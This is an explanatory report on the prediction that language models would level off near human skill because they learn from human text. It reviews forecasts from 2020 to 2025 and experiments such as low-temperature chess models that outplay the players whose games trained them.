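# Predictions that language models would plateau near human level, compared with capability results from 2020 to 2025

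## What is the imitation ceiling, and what would count as reaching it?

The imitation ceiling is a claimed limit on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. These models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so many observers expected their abilities to rise towards the writers' and then level off, at least until developers added another kind of training. If they were right, the trend from OpenAI's GPT-2 through GPT-4 should not be extended far beyond human ability, but if they were wrong, there is no special reason for it to level off there.

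### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) a probability of coming next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the model is trained. The program starts with random weights, reads a sequence, predicts each token from the ones before it, computes a loss that measures how bad the predictions were, and adjusts the weights to make the actual sequence more probable. Repeating this over a very large body of text is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

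A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both occur in its training text. It becomes useful when the user writes the prompt so that the right answer is also the likely continuation. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up new tasks from a few examples. The essay *Scaling hypothesis* treats this ability as the model's main advance over GPT-2.

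Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers often begin with fine-tuning, which is still prediction, but on a smaller set of demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In RL from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a separate program (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. In RL from verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer is right. Human feedback has its own ceiling, because the people judging must be able to recognise the better answer. Checking a sum with a program avoids that limit.

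*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in unusual detail a form of training that checks the model's answers. The researchers took a base model and, without fine-tuning it first, gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Automatic rules rewarded correct final answers and the required layout; for code, a compiler ran the program against test cases. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for that problem. Although the researchers didn't show the model how to reason, its chain of thought (the working it writes before the answer) grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

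Sources differ on how much of such a gain RL creates and how much was already there. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. The harness, or scaffolding, is the software around a model that feeds it prompts, runs tools and passes results back. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes instead that RL *teaches* models to solve science problems and write code.

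### Log-perplexity

Developers measure a base model by its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stood at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

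Raschka's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and, given "I", a model assigns "really" a probability of 0.02, "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.01 (the numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 3.38. Raising $e$ to that power gives a perplexity of about 29, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 29 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.04 would lower the log-perplexity to 2.91. Some writers, including Greene, use base-2 logarithms, which only changes the unit to bits.

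Real figures can be much lower. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for later models. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so these figures can't be compared directly with the one for chocolate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that scores also depend on the tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens), which makes comparison between companies hard, and that the measure leaves out post-training.

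Nothing on this scale marks human level, but people can do the same task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants guess the next token in passages of web text, for a total of 18,530 guesses. Participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model roughly a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Seven people practiced for about five hours and did no better than the rest. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so part of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens. A second experiment estimated human perplexity from people's bets between pairs of candidate tokens, and people again did worse than small models.

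Language models surpassed people at predicting text years ago, so the imitation ceiling has to be a limit on the skills they learn by predicting it, such as proving theorems or diagnosing illness.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the case for a ceiling has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Pretraining adjusts a model towards a single end, reproducing text that people wrote.
2. That text shows at most human skill.
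3. A model adjusted only to reproduce text gains no more skill than the text shows. *(This is the step that needs evidence.)*
4. Therefore the skill of a model with no other training levels off near human level.

People usually leave premise 3 unstated, and it sounds harmless. The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reconstructs the reasoning behind it before arguing against it: a model could predict text perfectly by modelling the humans who write it, and it never needs to find proofs that no human can find, because they do not appear on the internet. A version of the premise also appears in technical work. DeepSeek said it skipped fine-tuning because models held to human examples of reasoning are "inherently capped" by them.

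Premise 2 has a fairly small flaw. The internet holds many games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, and a model that predicted Stockfish's moves perfectly would have to play as well as Stockfish. Excluding machine-generated records from the premise fixes this.

Premise 3 has a deeper problem, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *GPTs are predictors, not imitators* gives the example of someone who quickly multiplies two large primes and types the product, followed by the primes. A model that reads the product has to factor it to predict what follows. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because a human typed the numbers but an experiment produced them.

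A critic in the comments on that essay accepts its conclusion but rejects its reasoning. The critic objects that what a perfect predictor would need is weak evidence of what a real one, with limited computation, will learn. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers too, but that doesn't mean they can learn to do it. The objection seems right. Premise 3 can fail in principle, but only measurement can show whether any actual model has superhuman skill.

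A good text predictor reproduces mistakes where mistakes are likely. If the prompt looks like the work of a mediocre chess player, the best prediction is a mediocre move, even if the model could produce a better one. A base model's ordinary output can therefore understate its skill, which makes a low score weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems.

### What "human level" means

Millions of people wrote the training text, so "human level" could refer to the typical writer, the best individual expert in a field, or everything that people collectively know, and these levels differ greatly.

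DeepSeek's 77.9% on the AIME shows how far. The company compared it with the average score of human contestants, which it beat comfortably, and those contestants are already good at mathematics; the typical writer of web text would do much worse. But the people who set the competition knew the answer to every problem. Measured against what people collectively know, the same score falls 22 points short. Whether it beats the best individual depends on which contestant one picks, and the strongest do better than 77.9%. (The model had been through RL by then, so the score illustrates the yardsticks and tests nothing about base models.)

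Breadth also makes the ceiling harder to define. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that a system that only matched each specialist in the specialist's own field would already be far more capable than any one person. *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that GPT-4 had arguably already passed human intelligence by an objective measure. The test results behind that claim are compatible with a ceiling at the level of humanity's collective knowledge, but a ceiling that high would not reassure anyone who hoped that models would stay comparable to people.

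The best individual expert is the most useful standard for judging the prediction. The typical writer is too easy to beat, and it is very hard to test whether a model exceeds collective knowledge except by asking it for something no person knows.

### Three versions of the prediction

People who expected a plateau did not all expect the same thing to stop.

| Version | What would count against it |
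|---|---|
| Base models level off near human level | A base model that beats the best experts on questions whose answers were not in its training text, or a run of base models that pass expert level without slowing |
| Every system built on a language model levels off there, whatever its further training | Any such system that reliably outdoes the best experts in a field, or solves a problem no person had solved |
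| Base models level off, but RL or scaffolding carries systems past | Base models that pass expert level unaided, or systems with RL and scaffolding that stall at human level too |

The claim that every system has this ceiling is the strongest and the easiest to refute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, the model contributed to solving long-open problems in mathematics. Such a result is strong evidence against a ceiling on all systems, but not against a ceiling on base models, because GPT-6 Astra was trained with RL as well as pretraining.

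Finished models can improve rapidly with almost no change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL.

A plateau in the loss is evidence for the ceiling only if developers were still trying to lower the loss, because a laboratory that has turned its attention elsewhere can produce the same flat line. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's base models differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which in late 2025 could have been mistaken for a ceiling. But the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says RL from verifiable rewards gave so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute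 that was originally intended for pretraining". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits OpenAI's figures with a log-perplexity that fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

The argument is also getting harder to test, because it concerns models that learn from human text alone. Developers can now train a model on another model's output, a practice called distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) made it a design principle for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 that capabilities "should be learned, not inherited". Web pages also contain more and more machine-written text. A base model from 2026 that beat every expert would refute the argument less clearly than one from 2022, since some of its skill might have come from systems that had already been through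 RL.

### Two other reasons to expect a plateau

Two further predictions get mixed up with the imitation ceiling because they also end in a flat line.

The prediction that training text will run out is different from the imitation ceiling. A shortage of text could stall progress at any level, from below a competent adult to well above any expert, and log-perplexity should stop improving. Under an imitation ceiling, log-perplexity could keep falling as the model got better at guessing names, habits of style and typing errors, while its skill at mathematics or medicine stayed the same. General talk of a "wall" blurs the two predictions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) says that the pretraining paradigm "may be hitting a wall", a worry about the returns from scale that the loss figures of 2026 have since made out of date.

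The other prediction is that the architecture cannot reason or plan. Critics often blame the fact that a model writes one token at a time and cannot erase. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attributes the failures it studies to next-token training, not to the transformer, the network design that these models share. The objection about erasing is also weaker now, because a model can go back over a bad step even though it cannot delete it. DeepSeek's model, for example, wrote "wait" in the middle of an algebra problem and went back over its working.

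A broader form of the complaint is that a next-token predictor can only shuffle word frequencies. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds by comparing training to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction, though not every human thought is about reproduction. On this view, the training objective does not determine what computation the model performs. If the architecture were the obstacle, then unlike with an imitation ceiling, models would fail at planning problems that ordinary people solve, and training on text by more skilled writers would not help.

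## Who predicted a plateau near human level, and who predicted none?

Hardly any of these predictions appeared in a journal. People made them in essays, interviews and blog comments, usually while arguing about something else, and some people later reworded theirs. The argument picked up in 2020 because GPT-3 was so much better than GPT-2 that people wondered how far the same approach would go.

### Two readings of GPT-3

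The independent writer Gwern Branwen expected scaling to bring large improvements. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Branwen illustrates this for text by following one model through training and measuring its error in bits per character, which is the base-2 log-perplexity per character rather than per token.

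A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Once it has learned letter frequencies it needs about 5, and once it can spell, 3 or 4. At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines at a time. Further improvements look tiny. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, always picking "she" instead of choosing "he" or "she" at random saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimated that people need about 0.7 bits, over 0.4 fewer than the models of the time. He argued that this last gap contains most of what we call intelligence, since a model can only close it by getting causes, motives and common sense right. A model that closed it could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

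That argument only predicts progress up to human level. Predictions beyond that rest on the scaling hypothesis itself, which has no stopping point. Branwen left the outcome open, asking whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens out). The essay also lists reasons for doubt: there might not be enough text, the networks might have to be impossibly large, or a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason.

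Branwen made a numerical projection too. A formula that OpenAI had fitted to its own models gives the loss as

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training, in petaflop/s-days (one of these is a quadrillion operations a second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 used about 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much would give 1.24. Branwen thought that would still fall short of human level and, on what such a model would be able to do, wrote "I don't know."

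Alongside this projection, Branwen says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The comparison is wrong because 3.3 uses a base-2 logarithm and 1.73 appears to use a natural one. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, gives a loss of 2.2 for a model of GPT-2's size, so the real fall was closer to a fifth. If anything, this helps Branwen's case, because a smaller fall in loss produced the same jump in ability.

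The human figure of 0.7 bits is a bigger problem. Estimates from people guessing the next character range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits, and Shlegeris and colleagues later found that people were worse than small models at guessing tokens. If a model can predict text better than people while still being far behind them at most other things, then reaching 0.7 bits doesn't mean it has reached human-level skill.

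In a post, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models. Finnveden cautioned that even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman performance, because none of the benchmarks tested the limits of human ability. A model that beat them all would probably still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks.

In about December 2020, a natural language processing researcher who leaned towards scepticism about scaling gave a reason in the comments to expect less. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting a description of the task and a few worked examples into the prompt. Tested this way, the model could use only the regularities that the task happens to share with ordinary text, and the researcher wrote that this "may impose a lower ceiling on model performance than human performance". The claim is tentative, places the ceiling below human level, and does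 not cover models that developers train directly on labelled examples of the task.

Finnveden disagreed only about the height of the ceiling. A model that had learned perfectly from people using language, Finnveden argued, would be a perfect model of the average person in its training data. It would match people on every task, "though it wouldn't do much better". The two took opposite sides on scaling, but both expected models that imitate people to plateau at or below human level.

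The researcher didn't accept the average person either. People didn't write the internet's text by following instructions someone gave them. A model learns the many processes that produced that text, treats a prompt as more of the same, and sees rare or awkward situations too seldom to learn them well. On this view, models would fail in unusual cases as people demanded more reliability, and an average score could hide those failures. The researcher also distrusted human baselines. On SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests, people disagree about ambiguous questions, so a model that reaches the human score may only have reached the point where the test stops being informative. Testing the researcher's prediction therefore requires stronger evidence than a model beating humans on a benchmark.

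### The everyday version

Most people who believe language models will plateau near human level have probably never thought about it in detail. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (2022) responds to an argument its author heard at a housewarming party, that human intelligence and knowledge must limit language models because they learn from text humans wrote. The person who made the argument changed their mind a few minutes later. The author guessed that others often make the same assumption, but gave no evidence of how many do.

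This version of the prediction is unhedged and covers every language model, whatever training follows the first stage. Readers of the post mostly rejected it but accepted parts of it. One thought the claim that "GPT-8" could not exceed human capacity was technically false, but still expected some limit if developers trained it only to predict text, without RL. Another warned that the intelligence of the feedback process would limit how far a model trained on human feedback could improve.

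A more speculative comment suggested the opposite. If a prompt announced an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, a good enough predictor might write a valid proof, because one could plausibly appear on the internet one day.

### The case against a ceiling in 2023

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about the idea that language models would hit a ceiling near human level. Sutskever challenged it, though he agreed that a model that learns to predict people looks, on the surface, as if it can only copy them. He argued that a user could ask a good enough base model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but the model might be able to extrapolate how one would behave.

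When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, which for human text includes thoughts, feelings and ideas. In his view, a model that has learned how people's characteristics lead to their actions can work out what would follow from a combination of characteristics that nobody has. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". In the same interview he said the paradigm would go "really, really far" but probably wasn't quite the final form of artificial general intelligence.

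The weak point of the argument is the extrapolation. Training corrects a model against text that people have written, and the imaginary genius has written nothing. The model's predictions about such a person could be right or merely convincing, and we can't tell which from the argument alone.

By 2023, some people were presenting the absence of a ceiling at human level as basic knowledge. The sixth item in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) is that human performance on a task "isn't an upper bound" on what a language model can do.

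In *GPTs are predictors, not imitators*, published in April 2023, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He then asked whether the difficulty of this job is capped at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

Yudkowsky answers that predicting text is harder than writing it, and the multiplied primes are only one example. Anyone can make up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance after hearing the first three would have to understand the speaker extraordinarily well. People also make mistakes without trying, while a predictor has to know which mistake this person is about to make. The model also has less time, because it has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps, perhaps 200, while a person can spend an hour on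 a rap verse.

Yudkowsky concludes that being human would not be enough to do the model's job. Even if the model just becomes the writer for a moment, he thinks most of its task is to work out exactly who is writing, which is harder than then writing as that person would. He would also be surprised if a model trained for this job ended up thinking as humans do.

The critic who brought up lottery numbers also argued that the difficulty of the task can't be what separates models from people. Human brains predict what the senses will report, and without limits on computation that task is as hard as predicting the internet. Physicists, for example, had to model vast numbers of particle collisions to find the Higgs boson. The critic thought the important difference was how systems use limited resources, and that a sensible system wouldn't devote much to predicting "mongo". The critic divided human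 errors into random ones, which aren't worth predicting, and systematic ones, which a model can often predict most simply by imitating the faulty process that produced them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to compare the tasks in the abstract, and agreed that such a comparison would be false. He had meant the essay only to answer people who say that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. The two therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests, since the essay does not cover what an actual model will learn or when. Yudkowsky also wrote in it that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways.

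A later commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, called the essay a good point but still expected a plateau. The commenter predicted that models would know more than any person, think not far above human level, and perhaps be less creative. The commenter argued that being superb at predicting humans doesn't make a model able to predict something else. If we discovered intelligent aliens tomorrow, a language model could guess their next word only if they thought very much like us. Similarly, a model asked for the words of a superintelligence would give a human's idea of one. This argument directly answers Sutskever. The two disagree about whether a model is accurate outside the range of the people it learned from, which experiments can partly test.

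### A slowdown, with exceptions

In late 2023, *On the future of language models* (Cotton-Barratt, 2023) made the most careful case for a ceiling. Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the progress of base models should slow somewhere near peak human performance, because they get their human-like abilities by emulating human output. He therefore rejects, for base models, the common argument that human level is nothing special and that a system approaching it quickly will probably pass it. He calls it a "mistake-in-principle" to project the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

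Cotton-Barratt accepts that prediction is harder than imitation. An ideal predictor of human writing would probably know more about the world than humanity does, including which new scientific theories were plausible. But a real model has limited computation, learns only from text that exists, and poorly approximates even what that text could teach. Cotton-Barratt compares the models of 2023 to a workforce of fairly expert people who are all a bit drunk. In this comparison, improving the models is like sobering up the workers, which makes them more like good experts but doesn't obviously make them better than good experts.

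The prediction has three exceptions. It covers abilities like knowing the law or giving strategic advice, but not skills that belong to the training process, such as learning a language or generalising from patterns. It also exempts fine-tuning, which in this essay means any further training towards a measurable goal, so it includes RL. Cotton-Barratt expected fine-tuning with good enough data to take a model past the best human intuitive play at chess, but not soon past the best people at building a company. The last exception is scaffolding, which can give a model time to reflect. If reflection were the only way to improve further, the new limit might be what groups of people could do by working slowly and carefully.

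Developers could also combine these routes by having a model think at length, collecting its better answers and training the next model on them. Cotton-Barratt guessed that each such upgrade might cost between $100 million and $100 billion and called this "the slow, boring path to superintelligence". Under this forecast, progress would slow and then continue over several years.

A reader objected that the limit of next-token prediction is superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt replied that this misread the claim. Scaled-up models might well do superhuman things, but they would "break the trend line" near human level, because the mechanism that had been improving them would stop working and its replacements would probably be a bit slower. Another commenter pointed out that the argument holds only for data that people produce. How accurately a model learns to predict weather station readings doesn't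 depend on how well humans predict them, and the same is true of server logs and DNA sequences.

The meaning of "peak human performance" is also unclear. Cotton-Barratt also writes that language models emulate humanity's *collective* intelligence, which is well above anything the best individual can do. If progress slows only at the collective level, a base model could beat every living expert without contradicting the prediction. The best individual in each field is the fairer test, because Cotton-Barratt writes that a base model can approximate smart or knowledgeable people, but that anything significantly better needs another method.

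### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

The best-known and most recent prediction of a plateau is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025). David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players at the board game Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They wrote that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but that imitation alone has not produced superhuman intelligence and "likely cannot" do so "across many important topics and tasks".

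They give several reasons. One is that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, but this is the separate prediction of a data shortage. Another is that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". Only the third reason concerns imitation. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing human data can't contain them.

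They illustrate this with history. An AI trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by running experiments and revising their principles. A system that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The example is good evidence that text alone could not have settled some questions. It doesn't rule out discoveries that need no new observations, such as most discoveries in mathematics.

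Silver and Sutton exempt only some RL from the ceiling. When the reward is an expert's opinion of an answer, they think the expert's judgement "usually" puts an impenetrable ceiling on performance. They want rewards that come from consequences. An expert who marks a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is supplying a consequence. This second kind of human feedback has no such ceiling. Their main example of progress is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, generated a hundred million more through RL, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

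They draw the line slightly differently from Cotton-Barratt. He exempts everything after pretraining that has a measurable target, but they keep ordinary RL from human feedback under the ceiling. Silver put the case differently at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum later in 2025. According to Physics World, he said that giving AI the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer the deepest question, "which is how it can learn for itself to solve problems." That objection is about how a model learns, so it could still apply to one that outscored every expert.

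### A plateau for other reasons

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (April 2023), Steven Byrnes defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects language models to level off before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. Byrnes is one, but not because the models learn from human text. People often group him with these writers because of the essay's title. He writes that plateau-ists usually either have a theory that transformative AI needs something language models lack or estimate that data or computation will run out first.

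Byrnes's reasons are mainly theoretical, and the essay doesn't argue for them because explaining what language models lack might help someone build the missing part. In the comments he adds that reinforcement learning (RL) is far more central in the brain than in a language model, and that he thinks AI needs it to become dangerous. He doesn't count RL from human feedback because he sees it as only a finishing step. He also allows a weaker version of the prediction, in which language models slow down so much that some other approach reaches transformative AI first. He felt confident that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023, thought it unlikely in 2024, and was increasingly unsure about later years.

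In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He compares language models with chess engines, which show no sign of levelling off (Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, which crushes Stockfish 16) but still aren't going to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said that language models may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, which matter so much that the models will never become transformative. One could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would be stuck at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia.

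The new wording is clearer about what Byrnes believes but much harder to test. High scores on things models are good at don't count against it, and the note doesn't specify what they will always be bad at. It also doesn't mention human level, so results about the imitation ceiling can't support or refute it.

### Which of these can be scored

Some of the statements are too vague to score. The researcher's "may" in 2020 is compatible with any outcome, although the reasoning behind it suggests a test. Sutskever's "pretty decent degree" has no task, date or threshold. Branwen's essay forecasts a loss but not what a model with that loss could do. Yudkowsky's claim is about what a task requires in principle, so neither a strong model nor a weak one would be evidence for or against it. Claims that text prediction leads to superintelligence "in the limit" can't be scored either, because nobody will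 train a model to the limit.

The everyday version of the ceiling prediction is the easiest to check. Cotton-Barratt's is the most useful because it specifies what should slow down and roughly where, but testing it requires several successive base models, and a slowdown could have other causes. Silver and Sutton's prediction falls between the two. The words "likely" and "many important topics" allow for isolated exceptions, so refuting it would take superhuman results across a range of fields from a model never trained with a reward based on consequences.

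| Who | When | Version of the prediction | Exceptions allowed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | 2020 | No ceiling below human level; left open above it | None named | Loss keeps falling as models grow, but reasoning stops improving well short of people |
| Researcher commenting on Finnveden | About December 2020 | Base models may level off below human level | Models trained on the task itself | A prompted base model that matches careful people even on unusual cases |
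| Finnveden, in reply | About December 2020 | Base models level off at about the average person | None named | A base model far better than the average writer of its training text |
| The everyday version | Answered in 2022 | Every language model levels off at human level | None | Any language model that reliably outdoes the best experts or solves a problem nobody had solved |
| Sutskever, to Patel | March 2023 | No ceiling at human level for next-token prediction | Works "not indefinitely" | Too vague; repeated failure of strong base models to exceed the best people would count against it |
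| Yudkowsky | April 2023 | The training task sets no ceiling | Says nothing about what models will learn | None by measurement |
| Byrnes | April 2023, reworded June 2026 | Language models never become transformative, for reasons other than imitation | They may keep improving at some things | A language model that becomes transformative AI |
| Cotton-Barratt | Late 2023 | Progress of base models slows near peak human level | Fine-tuning, including RL; scaffolding; skills of the training process | Successive base models that pass the best experts without slowing |
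| Silver and Sutton | April 2025 | Learning from human data alone likely can't become superhuman across many important fields | RL with rewards based on consequences | A model without such rewards that outdoes the best experts in many of those fields |

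## Can a model trained on human records outperform the people who made them?

The argument for a ceiling depends on the claim that a model trained only to reproduce text gains no more skill than the text shows. It is hard to say whether GPT-3 outdid the millions of people who wrote its training text, because nobody measured their skill. The most direct tests of the claim are a few experiments in which researchers knew how skilled their sources were, because the sources were rated chess players or simulated experts with a set amount of knowledge.

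### Chess games by weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a chess website that rates its players. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models, called ChessFormers, learned to predict the next character in a text record of each game. Their training data did not include the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

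To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. If the model couldn't produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At temperature 1, the model plays a move with 30% probability 30% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

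Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" for a model outperforming every person who produced its training data. At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, which made the first almost 500 points better than anyone it had learned from. Neither model beat its rating cap at temperature 1, and the model capped at 1500 didn't beat its cap at all.

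Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Across 100 analysed games by the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. A weak player often plays reasonably well until one blunder loses the game. If different players blunder in different positions, the most likely move is seldom a blunder.

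The researchers think the third model failed because its training games were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the training sets with higher rating caps, which supports this explanation. However, they could only check positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. None of the three got much past 1500, so perhaps a network this small, playing without a board, couldn't have done better whatever games it learned from.

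The pattern fits Cotton-Barratt's comparison of models to a workforce of slightly drunk experts. Lowering the temperature is like sobering them up, which helps more the drunker they were.

Models can also fall well short of the people they imitate. *CHSM8* (2026) trained copies of a chess transformer rated about 1890 on the games of 14 individual players, including the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So. The copies matched their player's moves at most 3.2 percentage points more often than the original model did, and their ratings stayed within 40 points of the original's. This shows that training on a grandmaster's games does not by itself make a model play like a grandmaster, but it is weak evidence about what a model could learn from more games, because each player had only a few thousand.

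### When the likeliest answer is better than the writers

Suppose 60% of writers answer a question correctly and the other 40% split evenly among four wrong answers. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will give the right answer 60% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, but every time if it always chooses the most likely answer.

Temperatures in between give results in between. In most language models, temperature $\tau$ changes each probability $p(y)$ to

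$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau = 0.5$ squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the right answer gets $0.36/(0.36 + 4 \times 0.01)$, or 90%. At $\tau = 0.25$, the right answer gets 99.7%.

If 60% of writers share one mistake and 40% are right, the model is right 40% of the time at temperature 1, 31% at 0.5, and never if it always chooses the most likely answer. Lowering the temperature, which removed scattered mistakes, therefore makes a mistake shared by most writers more frequent.

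A model that chooses the most likely answer can be right even when only a minority of writers are. If 20% of writers give the right answer and no more than 5% give any one wrong answer, the right answer is still the most likely one. But the model can outperform every writer only if every writer gets some questions wrong and they don't all miss the same ones. If the same 60% of writers answer every question correctly, the model only matches them.

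Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect predictor then reproduces the average of the experts, and its expected score at temperature 1 is the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $R$ is the expected score, $\hat f$ is the model and $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the experts. An average can't be higher than the best score in it, so under this assumption the model can't outscore the best expert at temperature 1. At a low enough temperature, it can do so if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would score higher, averaged over the whole test, than the best single expert.

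This condition is weaker than a requirement for independent errors, though people often summarise it that way. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a theorem about majority votes between two options when the voters share training, methods or blind spots. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that these shared influences make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared influences never have that effect, the vote still converges on the truth, but more slowly than it would with independent errors. If they sometimes do, adding voters can't eliminate the resulting errors.

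Tests of language models illustrate how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the gap between the vote and the best model may come from including weaker models, since a vote can score below its best member even when errors are independent.

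Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. They also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the scores. But they had no scores for the people who wrote those models' training text, so this result shows only that lower temperatures help with language too.

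### Writers who know different things

A crowd can also beat its members because they know different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three routes by which a model could outperform its sources:

- **Skill denoising** removes scattered mistakes, as in the chess experiment.
- **Skill selection** takes each answer from the people who know that subject.
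- **Skill generalisation** combines what different people know to answer a question none of them could.

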